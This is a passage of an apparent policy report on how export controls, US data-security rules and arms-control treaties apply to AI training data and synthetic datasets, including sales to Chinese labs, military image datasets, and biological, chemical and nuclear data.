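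Chinese labs have alternatives to American suppliers. bayesiansapien (2026), summarising a visit to several labs by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that developers found the data on sale relatively poor in quality and preferred to build their own. *The data industry is still immature*, by tomwong001, gives the same account in such similar words that it probably describes the same visit. ByteDance and Alibaba have internal teams that build data. Both also run platforms that pay Chinese teachers, engineers and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan per training task, according to Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025), an academic comparison of the United States and China, concluded that their labelling industries are largely separate.

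Some of the foreign suppliers are not American, such as the Australian company Appen, which Palazzolo covers in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*. Some of the work is also done inside China. Feng and Cao (2025) visited Sapien AI, which hires labellers around the world and has about 60 employees in China labelling maps of Chinese streets for a self-driving system. A US rule that applied only to data leaving American territory would not cover labelling done in China.

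### Dagher's argument

In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026), a law and doctoral student at Yale, argued that the US government should stop American companies from selling specialised training data to Chinese labs. He was writing after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones, and said these companies had helped to train models like Kimi. Every AI model depends on chips and training data, he argued, but Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China and ignores the companies that build data for Chinese labs.

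Experiments such as s1 support part of this argument by showing that a small, carefully chosen dataset can greatly improve a language model. But they do not show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from American suppliers. To find out, its developer would have to retrain the model without the purchased data. Chinese labs prefer in-house data, which suggests that the share may be small.

Dagher claims that "existing law" could stop the sales. He relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict dealings with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency. The Justice Department already uses it to restrict sales of Americans' personal data, but that rule would not cover most of the trade in AI training data. Dagher wants the department's National Security Division to write a second rule for training data, which it could do without Congress.

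### What the Justice Department's rule covers

The rule took effect in April 2025. It applies when an American person or company gives access to bulk sensitive personal data about Americans to China, Russia, certain other countries, or people and firms closely tied to them. The categories include health, financial and genomic data, precise location, and biometric identifiers such as facial images. Data counts as "bulk" when it covers more than a set number of people. That number is 10,000 for health or financial data and as low as 100 for human genomic data.

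The rule prohibits data brokerage, which includes selling or licensing such data to a buyer who did not collect it from the people concerned. It allows employment, investment and supplier contracts that involve the data, but only if the American company meets federal security requirements. A data company that hired people in China to label thousands of American medical scans would have to meet those requirements.

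The rule does not cover mathematics solutions, spreadsheet tasks or pictures of tanks, because its definition of sensitive personal data excludes anything that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets. But the workplace records Mercor has bought include thousands of hours of Zoom meetings, which contain faces and voices. Reselling these recordings to a Chinese lab could break the rule if they showed enough Americans. None of the reports alleges that Mercor has done this.

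The rule's definition of bulk data applies whether or not the seller has anonymised, pseudonymised, de-identified or encrypted the records. The definition does not mention synthetic data, so whether the rule covers a synthetic dataset depends on how the seller made it.

Suppose an American hospital group wants to sell a version of 50,000 patients' records to a company in Shanghai. If it replaces the time and place of each admission but keeps the real diagnosis, the sale is almost certainly illegal, because every row still describes an actual patient. The group could instead fit a generative model to the records and sell only the invented patients it produces. That sale is probably lawful, because no row needs to correspond to a real person.

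The second conclusion fails if the model has memorised real patients' records, which Vallevik and colleagues warn can happen. In one of the rule's own examples, a company trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and licenses the chatbot to its parent company in a restricted country. The licence counts as a prohibited sale if the company knows or should know that users could extract the training data. By analogy, a seller of synthetic records would be wise to check them for copies of real records before selling them. It is unclear whether the threshold of 10,000 would apply to the patients whose records had leaked or to everyone in the original data.

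### Extending the rule to training data

Dagher would keep the structure of the personal-data rule but change what it covers. The new rule could prohibit or restrict "covered AI development services" and list the data types included, from expert-written reasoning to practice environments. It could also name the AI developers it applies to, and officials would update both lists. It would cover data a company makes to a customer's specification, and would exempt open-source environments and publicly available datasets.

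He chose that limit for legal reasons. The Berman Amendment to IEEPA bars the president from using the statute to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and photographs. Federal courts relied on it in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. The Treasury has long read the amendment as protecting only material that already exists when the parties make their deal, so a contract to produce new data is less likely to be protected than the sale of a finished collection. A rule on commissioned services would also be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on selling information, because the Supreme Court treated the sale of pharmacy records as a matter of speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011).

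The same limit would leave a gap for resold datasets, which Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter, argues are the most profitable product that training-data companies have. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, whereas selling a finished dataset a second time costs almost nothing. Surge AI already offers ready-made datasets. A dataset that a company sells privately to five customers is neither public nor made for any one of them, and Dagher's outline does not settle whether the rule would cover it. Exempting such datasets would let sellers finish one before looking for a Chinese buyer, while covering them would bring back the objection under the Berman Amendment.

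Synthetic data would be especially likely to fall outside the restrictions. Dagher's example of a restricted data type is "expert-crafted reasoning traces", but a language model wrote the reasoning in s1 and OpenThoughts. A company can also generate such data in advance, without instructions from a customer. Officials could add model-written reasoning to the list, but they would then be restricting private sales of data very similar to what others publish for free.

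Dagher argued that data companies can easily check who is buying because they serve only a handful of well-known customers, unlike an AI company with millions of users. He was answering an objection he expected from critics, that data is difficult to control. Mercor's accounts support his argument for now, since about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build large AI models. But 茄子 also reports that Mercor expects that share to fall below a third by 2030, as it sells more to start-ups and ordinary businesses. With more customers, it would be easier for a Chinese lab to buy through an intermediary.

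He also pointed out that people who report IEEPA violations can be rewarded. Under an existing whistleblower law, they can receive 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties, paid from a $300 million fund. This could be effective in an industry with tens of thousands of contractors, but only if they know whom they are working for, since someone who writes chemistry problems for an unnamed client would have no violation to report.

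Dagher's last argument was that a rule would raise China's costs even if some sellers evaded it, as the chip controls do despite smuggling. It probably would, but by less than the chip controls do, because Chinese labs already produce much of their own data and cannot easily replace the best American chips. Investors are also funding more Chinese data production. UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly raising $300 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

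King wrote that Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing did not answer the New York Post's questions in August 2026. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, told the paper that companies wanting government contracts should stop working for Chinese firms that the Pentagon has linked to the military. The government could require this through a condition in federal contracts, without an export control. By December, Mercor's chief executive was defending the sales as a tiny part of the business, while the founders of two other data companies, Scale AI and Micro1, criticised them. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win customers there, including Chinese model developers.

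### "Support" for training AI models in China

The Commerce Department's export rules may already cover a few of the most worrying sales. On 13 May 2025, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a policy statement on training AI models for parties headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The statement lists three activities that may require a licence (BIS, 2025). Two of them involve hardware, not datasets: exporting advanced chips, or equipment that contains them, to a data centre that will train such models, and transferring chips already abroad for that purpose.

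The third activity is much broader. It covers any "U.S. person" who provides "support", or performs any contract, service or employment, knowing that the work may assist the training of AI models for those parties. A contract to write 10,000 programming problems for a lab in Beijing clearly may assist training. The export regulations also list selling as an example of support, so selling a ready-made dataset could count as well. It would not matter whether the dataset appeared on a control list, or whether the workers who wrote it were in California or Manila.

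Like the other two activities, that item applies only when the person knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Without this limit, which appears in the sentence introducing all three, it would cover nearly every sale to a Chinese lab. Under this rule, an American company would need a licence to make radar images of American ships for a Chinese naval reconnaissance unit, but not to sell an imitation of Excel to an ordinary Chinese developer.

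In the export regulations, "military intelligence" also covers only the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces, so a Chinese company can be on the Pentagon's list of military companies without falling into this category. A seller should still ask questions about a listed company, because "knowledge" under the regulations includes awareness of a high probability. BIS warned exporters not to "self-blind", meaning that they cannot avoid the rule by choosing not to find out what a customer does. This test is hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, because training on the same mathematics problems improves the model for every user, and the data company may have no way of knowing who the users will be.

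The bureau can also act against the buyer. BIS stated that it may add foreign companies to its Entity List if they train models that could support either of these uses, even if nobody has broken a rule. The list imposes licence requirements on exports to named parties. Whether a listing would stop a dataset from reaching a company depends on whether the dataset counts as technology or software under the export regulations. Since the 2025 statement, the department has introduced another rule affecting Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

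## Do existing control lists cover synthetic datasets?

Control lists have no heading for training data. A dataset needs a licence under them only if it counts as technology, software or a military "library" and is closely enough connected to another item on the list. A synthetic dataset made to train a weapon probably meets both conditions, and one made for driving or mathematics probably doesn't. For datasets between these extremes, the answer is often unclear because governments worded the conditions for things like blueprints, manuals and computer programs.

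### Technology, software and libraries

Many countries copy their definitions from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022), which defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". This information can be technical assistance, such as training or consulting, or technical data, such as blueprints, diagrams, models, formulae, tables and manuals. "Development" includes every stage before serial production, from design research to prototype testing. A company would normally train the recognition model for a new missile during those stages.

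The word "necessary" in the definition cannot mean "irreplaceable", because the definition names blueprints, and an engineer could draw a different blueprint. That reading would also exclude almost every dataset, since a developer could usually train on a different one. Most items that are excluded are therefore excluded later, by the test of what is "required".

Software is one or more programs, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. Pictures and labels contain no instructions, so an image dataset is not software. Nvidia's 15 million Python problems are harder to classify because each comes with a solution that is a program. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) treats source code as technology, so the same files could fall under different headings in different countries.

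The heading a dataset falls under matters because the tests differ. Entry ML22 controls technology "required" to develop, produce, operate, maintain or repair anything on the Munitions List. This covers only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". General knowledge that would help to build a car or a washing machine as well as a missile does not qualify. Information that does qualify stays controlled even if it is also useful for an unlisted product, such as a civilian one.

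Entry ML21 controls software "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce, operate or maintain listed equipment. It also covers software specially designed for military use that simulates weapon systems or military scenarios. Software that generates synthetic data can therefore need a licence even when the data does not. The Wassenaar lists give special meanings only to terms printed in quotation marks, and "specially designed" is not one of them. It has its dictionary meaning, which leaves national officials some room to disagree.

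A less familiar entry, ML17.f, controls "libraries" specially designed or modified for military use with listed systems. A library is a technical database, "reference to which may enhance the performance" of equipment. The information only has to be capable of improving performance, which is a much lower threshold than the one for technology. The words "reference to" fit a table of radar signatures that an aircraft's warning system consults in flight, but they fit a training set less well, because a neural network does not consult its training data after training.

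### The American versions

The United States controls exports under two sets of rules. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) apply to "defense articles", the items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to dual-use items and to some military items that are not on that list.

The ITAR use the term "technical data" where Wassenaar uses "technology". The definition in eCFR's *Technical data* covers information, such as photographs, that is required for the design, development, production, operation, testing or modification of a defense article. "Modification" could matter for AI, because an army that wants an existing missile to recognise a new target may need only new data and another round of training. The definition also includes classified information relating to defense articles, and software directly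 related to them. It excludes scientific, mathematical and engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines technology in the EAR much as Wassenaar does, but gives a longer list of the forms it can take, including photographs, tables, computer-aided design files and electronic media. A seller would struggle to argue that a collection of images falls outside the definition because of its form.

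The bureau explains "required" with the example of a product that needs a licence if it operates at 400 MHz or more. With production technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can reach only 399 MHz, but by adding D and E it can reach 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required" technology, although the manufacturer uses all five.

This is hard to apply to a dataset that raises a recogniser's accuracy from 80% to 88%, for example, because entries for military equipment seldom include an accuracy threshold. The bureau's partial answer is that where an entry covers aircraft "specially designed for a military use" and gives no numbers, the military use is itself the controlled characteristic. Any technology peculiar to making the aircraft military is then required, "regardless of significance". On that reading, a small improvement is enough if the data serves a distinctively military function.

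Unlike Wassenaar, the bureau also defines "specially designed". Its definition covers any software for use in or with a listed item, but excludes several groups, including software developed for general purposes or knowingly for both listed and ordinary unlisted products. The developers must be able to show this purpose with documents from the time, such as contracts or marketing plans. The developers of a driving simulator could easily do so, but a company that adapted the simulator for a missile manufacturer and only afterwards thought of selling the result to carmakers could not. The ITAR have a similar test in eCFR's *Specially designed*, which also applies to both physical goods and software.

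### What a dataset's labels reveal

Kolja Brockmann applied these tests to AI in a 2026 analysis for SIPRI and concluded that technical data could "conceivably" include training data. Brockmann found that many states are unclear about how to apply the rules to AI and suggested that exporters look for clues at each stage of a system's development.

Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as required, even if the finished model did. Raw data does not give anyone a particular capability either. But developers then select, structure, label and augment it, and each choice shows more of what they want the model to do. An exporter can use these choices to judge how far the dataset enables a controlled function. This is easiest when an arms producer labels its own data or orders a proprietary dataset, as Brockmann says many do.

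The method should work particularly well for simulations, because someone has to choose everything in them. An official would learn more about the purpose of Liiv and colleagues' drone pictures from the script that generated them than from the pictures.

However, whether information is "required" depends on what it contributes to a product, rather than on its purpose. A badly made dataset could be intended for a weapon and contribute nothing to it. Purpose is more relevant to "specially designed", but that test applies to software and libraries, not to technology. Labels therefore help only indirectly with the "required" test, which most datasets would face. They help because a detector trained on labelled pictures learns the categories in the labels.

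Brockmann also acknowledged that the method fails for off-the-shelf datasets that have many uses, some of them military. He wrote that controlling all transfers of such data would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

### Three datasets put to the tests

A company might want to sell three kinds of synthetic dataset privately to buyers abroad. The first contains simulated infrared views of a combat aircraft, labelled for a missile's seeker, the sensor that finds and follows the target. The second contains simulated street scenes for training self-driving cars. The third contains mathematics problems with solutions written by a language model.

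| Test | Infrared aircraft views | Street scenes | Mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it software? | No, unless the seller includes the rendering scripts | No, although the simulator is | No |
| Is it information for developing a product? | Yes, a missile seeker | Yes, a driving system | Yes, a language model |
| Is the product on the Munitions List? | Yes | Not if it is for ordinary cars | No |
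| Is the dataset "required"? | Probably | No | No |
| Is it a military "library"? | Possibly | No | No |
| Is it ITAR technical data? | Probably | No | No |
| Likely result | Needs a licence | No licence | No licence |

The infrared dataset could be connected to the Munitions List through the seeker it trains or the aircraft it shows. The connection through the seeker is stronger, because the list includes guidance equipment and infrared imaging equipment specially designed for military use, which covers a missile seeker under almost any classification. Pictures of the outside of an aircraft do little to help anyone build one. They might reveal how well its coatings hide its heat, but that is far from enough to reproduce them.

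It is doubtful whether the dataset is "required" for the seeker. A seller could argue that the buyer's own recordings gave the seeker its ability and that the simulated views merely helped. Liiv and colleagues' results partly support this, since a small set of real thermal images usually helped their detectors more than a large synthetic one. The bureau's phrase "regardless of significance" is a good counterargument under the EAR, but Wassenaar's definition has no equivalent. Even so, labelled views of a combat aircraft in a particular missile's waveband have hardly any use except helping that missile hit the aircraft, so most licensing officers would probably consider them "peculiarly responsible" for the seeker's ability.

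If officials did not, they could apply the library entry. The entry would fit best if the seeker stored the simulated views and compared each new image with them. If the company had used the views only to train a neural network, officials would have to stretch the meaning of "reference".

Street scenes fail because they serve no listed product. A driving system may use a controlled sensor, such as one of the faster thermal cameras, but pictures of streets do not make a camera record more frames per second. The case is less clear when an army buys the same scenes to train a driverless supply truck, since a military truck may well be a listed item and the scenes would help it to drive. But they would help a delivery van in the same way, so they are like technologies A, B and C in the bureau's example. If the seller added checkpoints, minefields and convoys, that extra material could be required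 technology. Without it, only a catch-all control could stop the sale.

The mathematics solutions are the easiest to classify. Language models are not on the Munitions List, and the ITAR exclude mathematical principles commonly taught in schools and universities, which would include nearly everything needed for a competition such as the AIME. The EAR glossary refers to an entry for model weights, 4E091, but that entry probably does not cover the data used to train the model, because the letter E classes weights as technology and the bureau describes required technology as serving a commodity or software.

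The subject of the problems could change this result. Ten thousand worked solutions on steering a missile towards a turning aircraft could be technical data in the traditional sense, whether or not anyone trained a model on them, because an engineer could read them and learn how to design a guidance system. Text datasets therefore need to be checked for what a person could learn from them as well as what a model could, but a seller with millions of model-written pages may not have read most of them.

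A dataset like the TNO team's tank pictures falls between the infrared and driving examples. The buyer might put the resulting detector on an ordinary civilian drone, which is not on the Munitions List. But ML21 also covers software specially designed to let unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment. If the detector does that, it is a listed item, and the tank pictures could be technology required to develop it. Whether the detector is listed therefore depends on whether finding tanks from the air counts as a military function of some listed system. It surely does for a drone that attacks what it finds, but officials in different countries could reasonably disagree about one that only takes photographs.

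### Does it matter that the data is synthetic?

None of these definitions mentions where information comes from. Formulae, tables and models are examples of technical data, and engineers have always calculated many of their tables instead of measuring them. Calling a dataset synthetic therefore does not by itself exempt it from control. The way a dataset is made can still affect whether it is controlled, because it affects what the data contains and what it can be used for.

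Images from a controlled simulator do not automatically need a licence. MOCEM, the French defence ministry's radar simulator, might well count as software specially designed for military use. ML21 covers such software but has no clause about its output, so officials would have to assess the images separately under ML22. The Bureau of Industry and Security follows a similar principle in dividing work between the two American systems, the ITAR and the EAR. Technical data about an ITAR component does not become subject to the EAR merely because someone produced it with EAR equipment.

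With a large set of 3D models and the radar images that MOCEM produces from them, a buyer could train a neural network to imitate MOCEM. Such a dataset would help to develop software much like the controlled program, and might count as technology required for that software. A few thousand images of ten vehicles, without the 3D models, would be much less useful for this.

A dataset can also show something that does not exist. Suppose the infrared company replaced the real fighter with an invented one. The pictures could no longer reveal anything about a real aircraft, but the missile seeker would still be real, so the stronger of the two connections would remain. However, radar experiments by Raeker and colleagues suggest that pictures of the wrong vehicles are much less useful than pictures of the right ones. A dataset of invented fighters would therefore be less likely to count as peculiarly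 responsible for the seeker's performance, although it might still train the seeker to distinguish aircraft from decoy flares.

The exception is an invented aircraft that is a serious design. "Development" includes design concepts, so detailed plans of a military aircraft can be controlled technology before anyone has built it. The EAR also treat a modified design as a new item with its own technology. A rough 3D shape from a game studio would clearly not be controlled, but an aerodynamic dataset for a workable new combat drone could be.

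The hardest case is synthetic data that closely matches secret measurements. A company might estimate a stealth aircraft's heat signature from public photographs, textbook physics and guesses about its engines. If the estimate is accurate enough to train a seeker, it serves the same purpose as the real measurements and should also meet the "required" test. Building the dataset from public sources does not exempt it, because the exemption for public information covers what people can actually obtain, and nobody else has this dataset.

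To prove that the estimate is accurate, an official would have to compare it with the secret measurements, and a refusal based on that comparison would reveal to the company that it had guessed well. Officials could avoid this by looking only at the dataset's subject and labels, but they would then treat poor approximations like good ones and require licences for some data of no military value.

If the developer fitted a generative model directly to the secret measurements, any record that the model memorised and reproduced would still be classified information under the ITAR definition, however the file was labelled. Only someone with access to the original measurements could check for such records.

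### Published data and basic research

A dataset that meets every test for control may still be exempt. ML22 does not apply to technology that is "in the public domain", to basic scientific research, or to the minimum information needed for a patent application. Information is in the public domain once someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

OpenThoughts easily meets this definition, but only the published part of the Air Force's SAMPLE radar dataset does. A dataset on a website that admits only approved applicants would not qualify. Charging for a dataset does not by itself rule out publication, because the ITAR's list of public sources, which Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available* reproduces, includes publications sold at newsstands and subscriptions available to anyone who wants them.

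Wassenaar exempts basic research, but only work undertaken mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". Most people who build a training set want a working system, which is almost by definition a practical aim. A physicist simulating how hot surfaces emit infrared light could use the exemption, but a team that used the same simulation to produce 50,000 labelled images of fighter aircraft probably could not.

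American rules are looser for researchers who plan to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The exemption does not cover controlled material that someone gives them for the research. If a missile company lent its confidential seeker images to a university, the university could not send them to a partner abroad just because it meant to publish a paper about them. According to FindLaw's *Public domain*, university work stops being fundamental research under the ITAR if the university accepts restrictions on publishing the results, or if the US government funds the work and imposes specific controls on access and dissemination.

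Posting a dataset openly has different effects under the two American systems. Under the EAR, posting information on a public website counts as publishing it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also treats material as published when someone submits it to a journal's editors or reviewers intending to make it public, and lists a "computer-readable dataset" and "imagery" among the examples. The drafters evidently thought that a dataset could be technology or software, because otherwise it would not need an exemption.

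The ITAR are stricter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), unlimited distribution in any form places information in the public domain only "after approval" by the responsible government department or agency. A company that uploaded its infrared dataset without approval would not free it from the rules and would probably break them. Guidance for researchers can obscure this. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* describes public-domain information as already published and includes websites without access controls. This helps someone who finds a dataset online, but it doesn't cover whether the person who made the dataset may post it.

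Wassenaar's definition leaves a similar gap. It covers technology that "has" been made available, so it protects later users more clearly than the first uploader. If national law treats an upload that foreigners can access as an export, the owner of a controlled dataset may need a licence to publish it, even though people who download it later do not need one.

Under the EAR, the exemption also has the odd effect that a seller may need a licence to send a controlled dataset to one carefully checked customer, but not to make it freely available to everyone. Few companies would give away a valuable product to avoid applying for a licence, but a government-funded laboratory with nothing to sell might. DeepSeek's release of its weights suggests that a firm that makes its money from something else might too.

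Legislators can make exceptions for files they consider dangerous enough. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, some encryption software remains under the EAR after publication. Certain files for producing firearms also remain under the EAR if someone posts them online in a format ready to load into a machine. A government could do the same for a dataset ready to train a weapon, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

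Under Wassenaar's wording, two kinds of control may also still apply after a dataset is published. The public-domain exemption belongs to ML22, and the library entry has no matching note, so a military library could in principle remain on the list after its owner publishes it. Technical assistance is the more practical concern. A seller can still charge a foreign missile manufacturer for advice on how to train with a public dataset, and that advice needs a licence if it is required technology and not itself public. The advice could be worth more than the dataset, since results with simulated data depend so much on the training method.

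## How do arms control and non-proliferation rules apply to synthetic datasets?

A dataset that no control list covers may still be illegal to sell, because some arms control rules depend on how the buyer plans to use it. These rules are strictest for weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons). States have agreed on much less for conventional weapons, which armies buy and sell legally, and for weapons that select their own targets. Yet the synthetic datasets with the clearest military uses, such as pictures of tanks and drones, are used for conventional weapons.

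### What the treaties forbid

The three main treaties on weapons of mass destruction long predate the market in training data, and none of them mentions datasets. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans member states from transferring biological weapons to anyone or assisting another state "in any way" to acquire them. Simulated data is not a biological weapon, so supplying it does not break the ban on transfers. But a government that supplied it to help another state develop such a weapon would break the ban on assistance.

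The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids its members to assist "anyone", including terrorist groups, in activities the convention prohibits. It defines chemical weapons by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless it is intended for a permitted use such as medicine or protection against chemical weapons. A new toxic molecule designed by an AI model therefore falls under the convention as soon as someone intends to use it as a weapon, even if it is not on any list.

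The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from helping others build nuclear weapons, but does not explicitly forbid its other members from doing so. Its export rule binds all members, but covers nuclear material and specially designed equipment, not information such as datasets. Controls on nuclear technology come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines and national law.

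All three treaties also commit their members to exchanging scientific information for peaceful purposes. A government that blocked every foreign sale of data about disease would find it hard to reconcile that with the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Resolution 1540

The treaties bind governments, which have to control companies and individuals through national law. By 2003, officials worried that many states did this badly or not at all. Negotiations to amend the treaties could have dragged on, according to SIPRI's *Appendix 11A*, so the United States went to the UN Security Council instead. The council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding on every member state.

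The resolution bars states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors trying to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also make it a crime for these actors to seek such weapons, and for others to assist or finance them. Someone who knowingly sold a terrorist group a dataset for developing a chemical weapon should therefore face prosecution anywhere in the world, even if the dataset was not on a control list.

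The duty to control exports is narrower. It applies to "related materials", which the council defined as materials, equipment and technology covered by relevant treaties and multilateral arrangements or included on national control lists. Resolution 1540 therefore requires states to control datasets that are already on a list, but not to add others. The WTO notes that neither the resolution nor the committee overseeing it requires any particular list. However, states must also set up "end-user controls", and a catch-all control is one way to do so.

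Resolution 1540 covers missiles and drones only if they are specially designed to deliver weapons of mass destruction. It would not apply to the simulated infrared views of a combat aircraft in the earlier example, because they would train an ordinary anti-aircraft missile.

Enforcement is weak. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* points out that the resolution does not require sanctions against states that do not comply. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) says the committee did not yet have a chair when the council prepared for its annual briefing on the subject in March 2026.

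### How a catch-all reaches an unlisted dataset

Kolja Brockmann concluded in an analysis for SIPRI that export controls already cover training data destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Catch-all controls cover such data when it is not on a control list. Suppose a European company simulates vibrations in fast-spinning machinery and sells the readings to train software that detects faults in turbines. The dataset is not on any control list, but catch-all controls could apply if a trading firm abroad orders a copy and intelligence officials believe the firm is buying it for a secret uranium enrichment programme, which also depends on fast-spinning machines.

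The company needs a licence once the authorities inform it of their suspicion. If only the company itself is suspicious, whether it needs a licence depends on the country, because EU law leaves that choice to each member state. The possible weapons use is enough, so nobody has to show that the dataset is "required" for a listed machine to reach a particular performance level.

The dataset still has to be an "item", which in EU law includes technology. The vibration data probably qualifies because it helps people operate machinery. Mathematics problems for a language model would be harder to fit into the definition, even if the customer were a weapons laboratory.

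The greater weakness is that somebody has to know about the buyer's plans. A customer who buys a machine tool may need installation, spare parts and repairs, which give the seller more chances to notice something odd, but a customer who downloads a dataset may never contact the seller again. Montiel (2025) makes a similar point in *Intangible Threats* about missile knowledge, which a recipient needs to obtain only once to keep, use and pass on.

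Montiel, a graduate student at American University, argues that the theory of nuclear weapons is widely published while the engineering of reliable long-range missiles remains closely guarded. If so, simulated data about missile flight could be more useful to a weapons programme than data about basic nuclear physics. His examples include a man who passed aeronautics software to a Chinese university with military ties and a company that sent aerospace data to China, but none involves a training set. He wants the Missile Technology Control Regime to add expertise as a category in its annex, though its members could ignore the change.

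### Forty thousand candidate molecules

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, describes the best-known example of AI-generated data with an obvious weapons use. A Swiss government laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American firm, to speak about how drug-discovery software could be misused. To find out, and to warn others, the firm's researchers directed their generative model towards toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In less than six hours, it produced about 40,000 candidates that scored above their chosen threshold.

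The researchers made none of the molecules and did not publish the list. They wrote that they could easily erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again. Their scores were only predictions. Some candidates would probably have been less toxic than predicted, or impossible to make, and the researchers did not try to find out which.

This output was a synthetic dataset, and its legal status depended almost entirely on purpose. The researchers wanted to warn governments, which is consistent with the Chemical Weapons Convention. If they had knowingly sold the same file to someone who wanted a weapon, they would have been assisting a prohibited activity. A control list that names particular chemicals would not cover any new molecule in the file, but the convention's definition and the catch-all controls would.

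Requiring a licence for the list would have done little to stop a capable buyer from generating another, because Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used an ordinary company server and a model trained on largely public data. A buyer with the list would still have to make a substance, and existing chemical controls apply at that stage. The experiment therefore supports controls on chemical ingredients and equipment at least as much as controls on data.

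### Tiered access to biological data

In biology, some researchers would rather restrict the data that dangerous models learn from. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would divide biological training data into tiers by hazard. One, published in *Science* in 2026, calls the tiers Biosecurity Data Levels, after laboratory biosafety levels. Most data would remain open, but users would have to show who they are and why they need access to the small part that could most help a model predict or design dangerous properties in pathogens.

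Such tiers are not export controls, but they could have a similar effect. A scientist at a domestic university might have to pass the same checks as a foreign one. This avoids an odd feature of licensing, which can stop a company from sending a file to a respected laboratory abroad while leaving it free to give the same file to a careless one at home.

Whether the tiers would cover synthetic data depends on how officials define them. A tier for measurements from certain laboratory experiments would exclude computer-generated data, but a tier for data that gives a model certain abilities would include synthetic data if it was accurate enough to teach them. The second definition is harder to apply, because someone would have to train a model on the data, or predict the result, before assigning the data to a tier.

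A tier system would need a rule for synthetic data derived from restricted data, even if it ignored all other synthetic data. Otherwise, somebody with authorised access could train a generator on the restricted measurements and publish its output. For other synthetic data, the simpler definition is arguably enough. A computer can check a solution to a mathematics problem, but checking a generated record in biology often takes a laboratory experiment. If a generator cannot produce accurate data about a pathogen without learning from real measurements, restricting those measurements also limits the supply of good synthetic data.

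### Nuclear information that is "born secret"

U.S. law already restricts information about nuclear weapons, whatever its source. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", plus data on producing special nuclear material and using it for energy, except data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it, while most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. As Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, the rule applies even to a student working from library books.

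The definition does not require a human author. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that applies the act, defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge", regardless of the medium. A synthetic dataset could therefore be Restricted Data even if its maker had never seen a classified document.

Under the regulations, officials also presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are restricted. They presume the same of the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if the information is mainly useful for weapons. They presume that basic physics, most information about civilian power reactors and the generic effects of nuclear weapons are unclassified. So simulated readings for detecting a fault in a power station should be safe to sell, but a large set of simulations of a warhead's core would not be.

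The rules are less clear about when a private company's data becomes secret. New information that fits the definition is presumed restricted until the Energy Department's Director of Classification decides. But the department may classify privately generated information only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides to in writing, and a public notice must follow. This suggests that a company's dataset might not be formally classified until one of them signs. A company that sold the dataset before then would still be taking a serious risk, because the statute has no exception for private work.

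A language model can write thousands of pages about bombs that look plausible but are wrong. Officials can restrict new information only if its release can reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk", and they must not classify it if they have significant doubt about the need. Useless data should therefore not be restricted. But people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the technical accuracy of suspected secrets in public material, because doing so could cause more damage, so the owner of a public dataset might never learn whether it was accurate.

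In the main court case, the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979 to stop it from publishing an article by Howard Morland, who had used interviews and public sources to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had previously disclosed together. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, but the government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the doctrine.

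Zhang and Henderson argue by analogy that an AI model's answer could be Restricted Data even if the model assembled it from public sources. They add that the weights of an openly released model might be restricted if users could retrieve nuclear secrets from them. The argument applies more easily to a text dataset than to weights, since a reader needs no special technique to extract the information. Criminal penalties still require an intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson think a court might infer this reason to believe from the danger of the information, as the judge in 1979 appeared to do.

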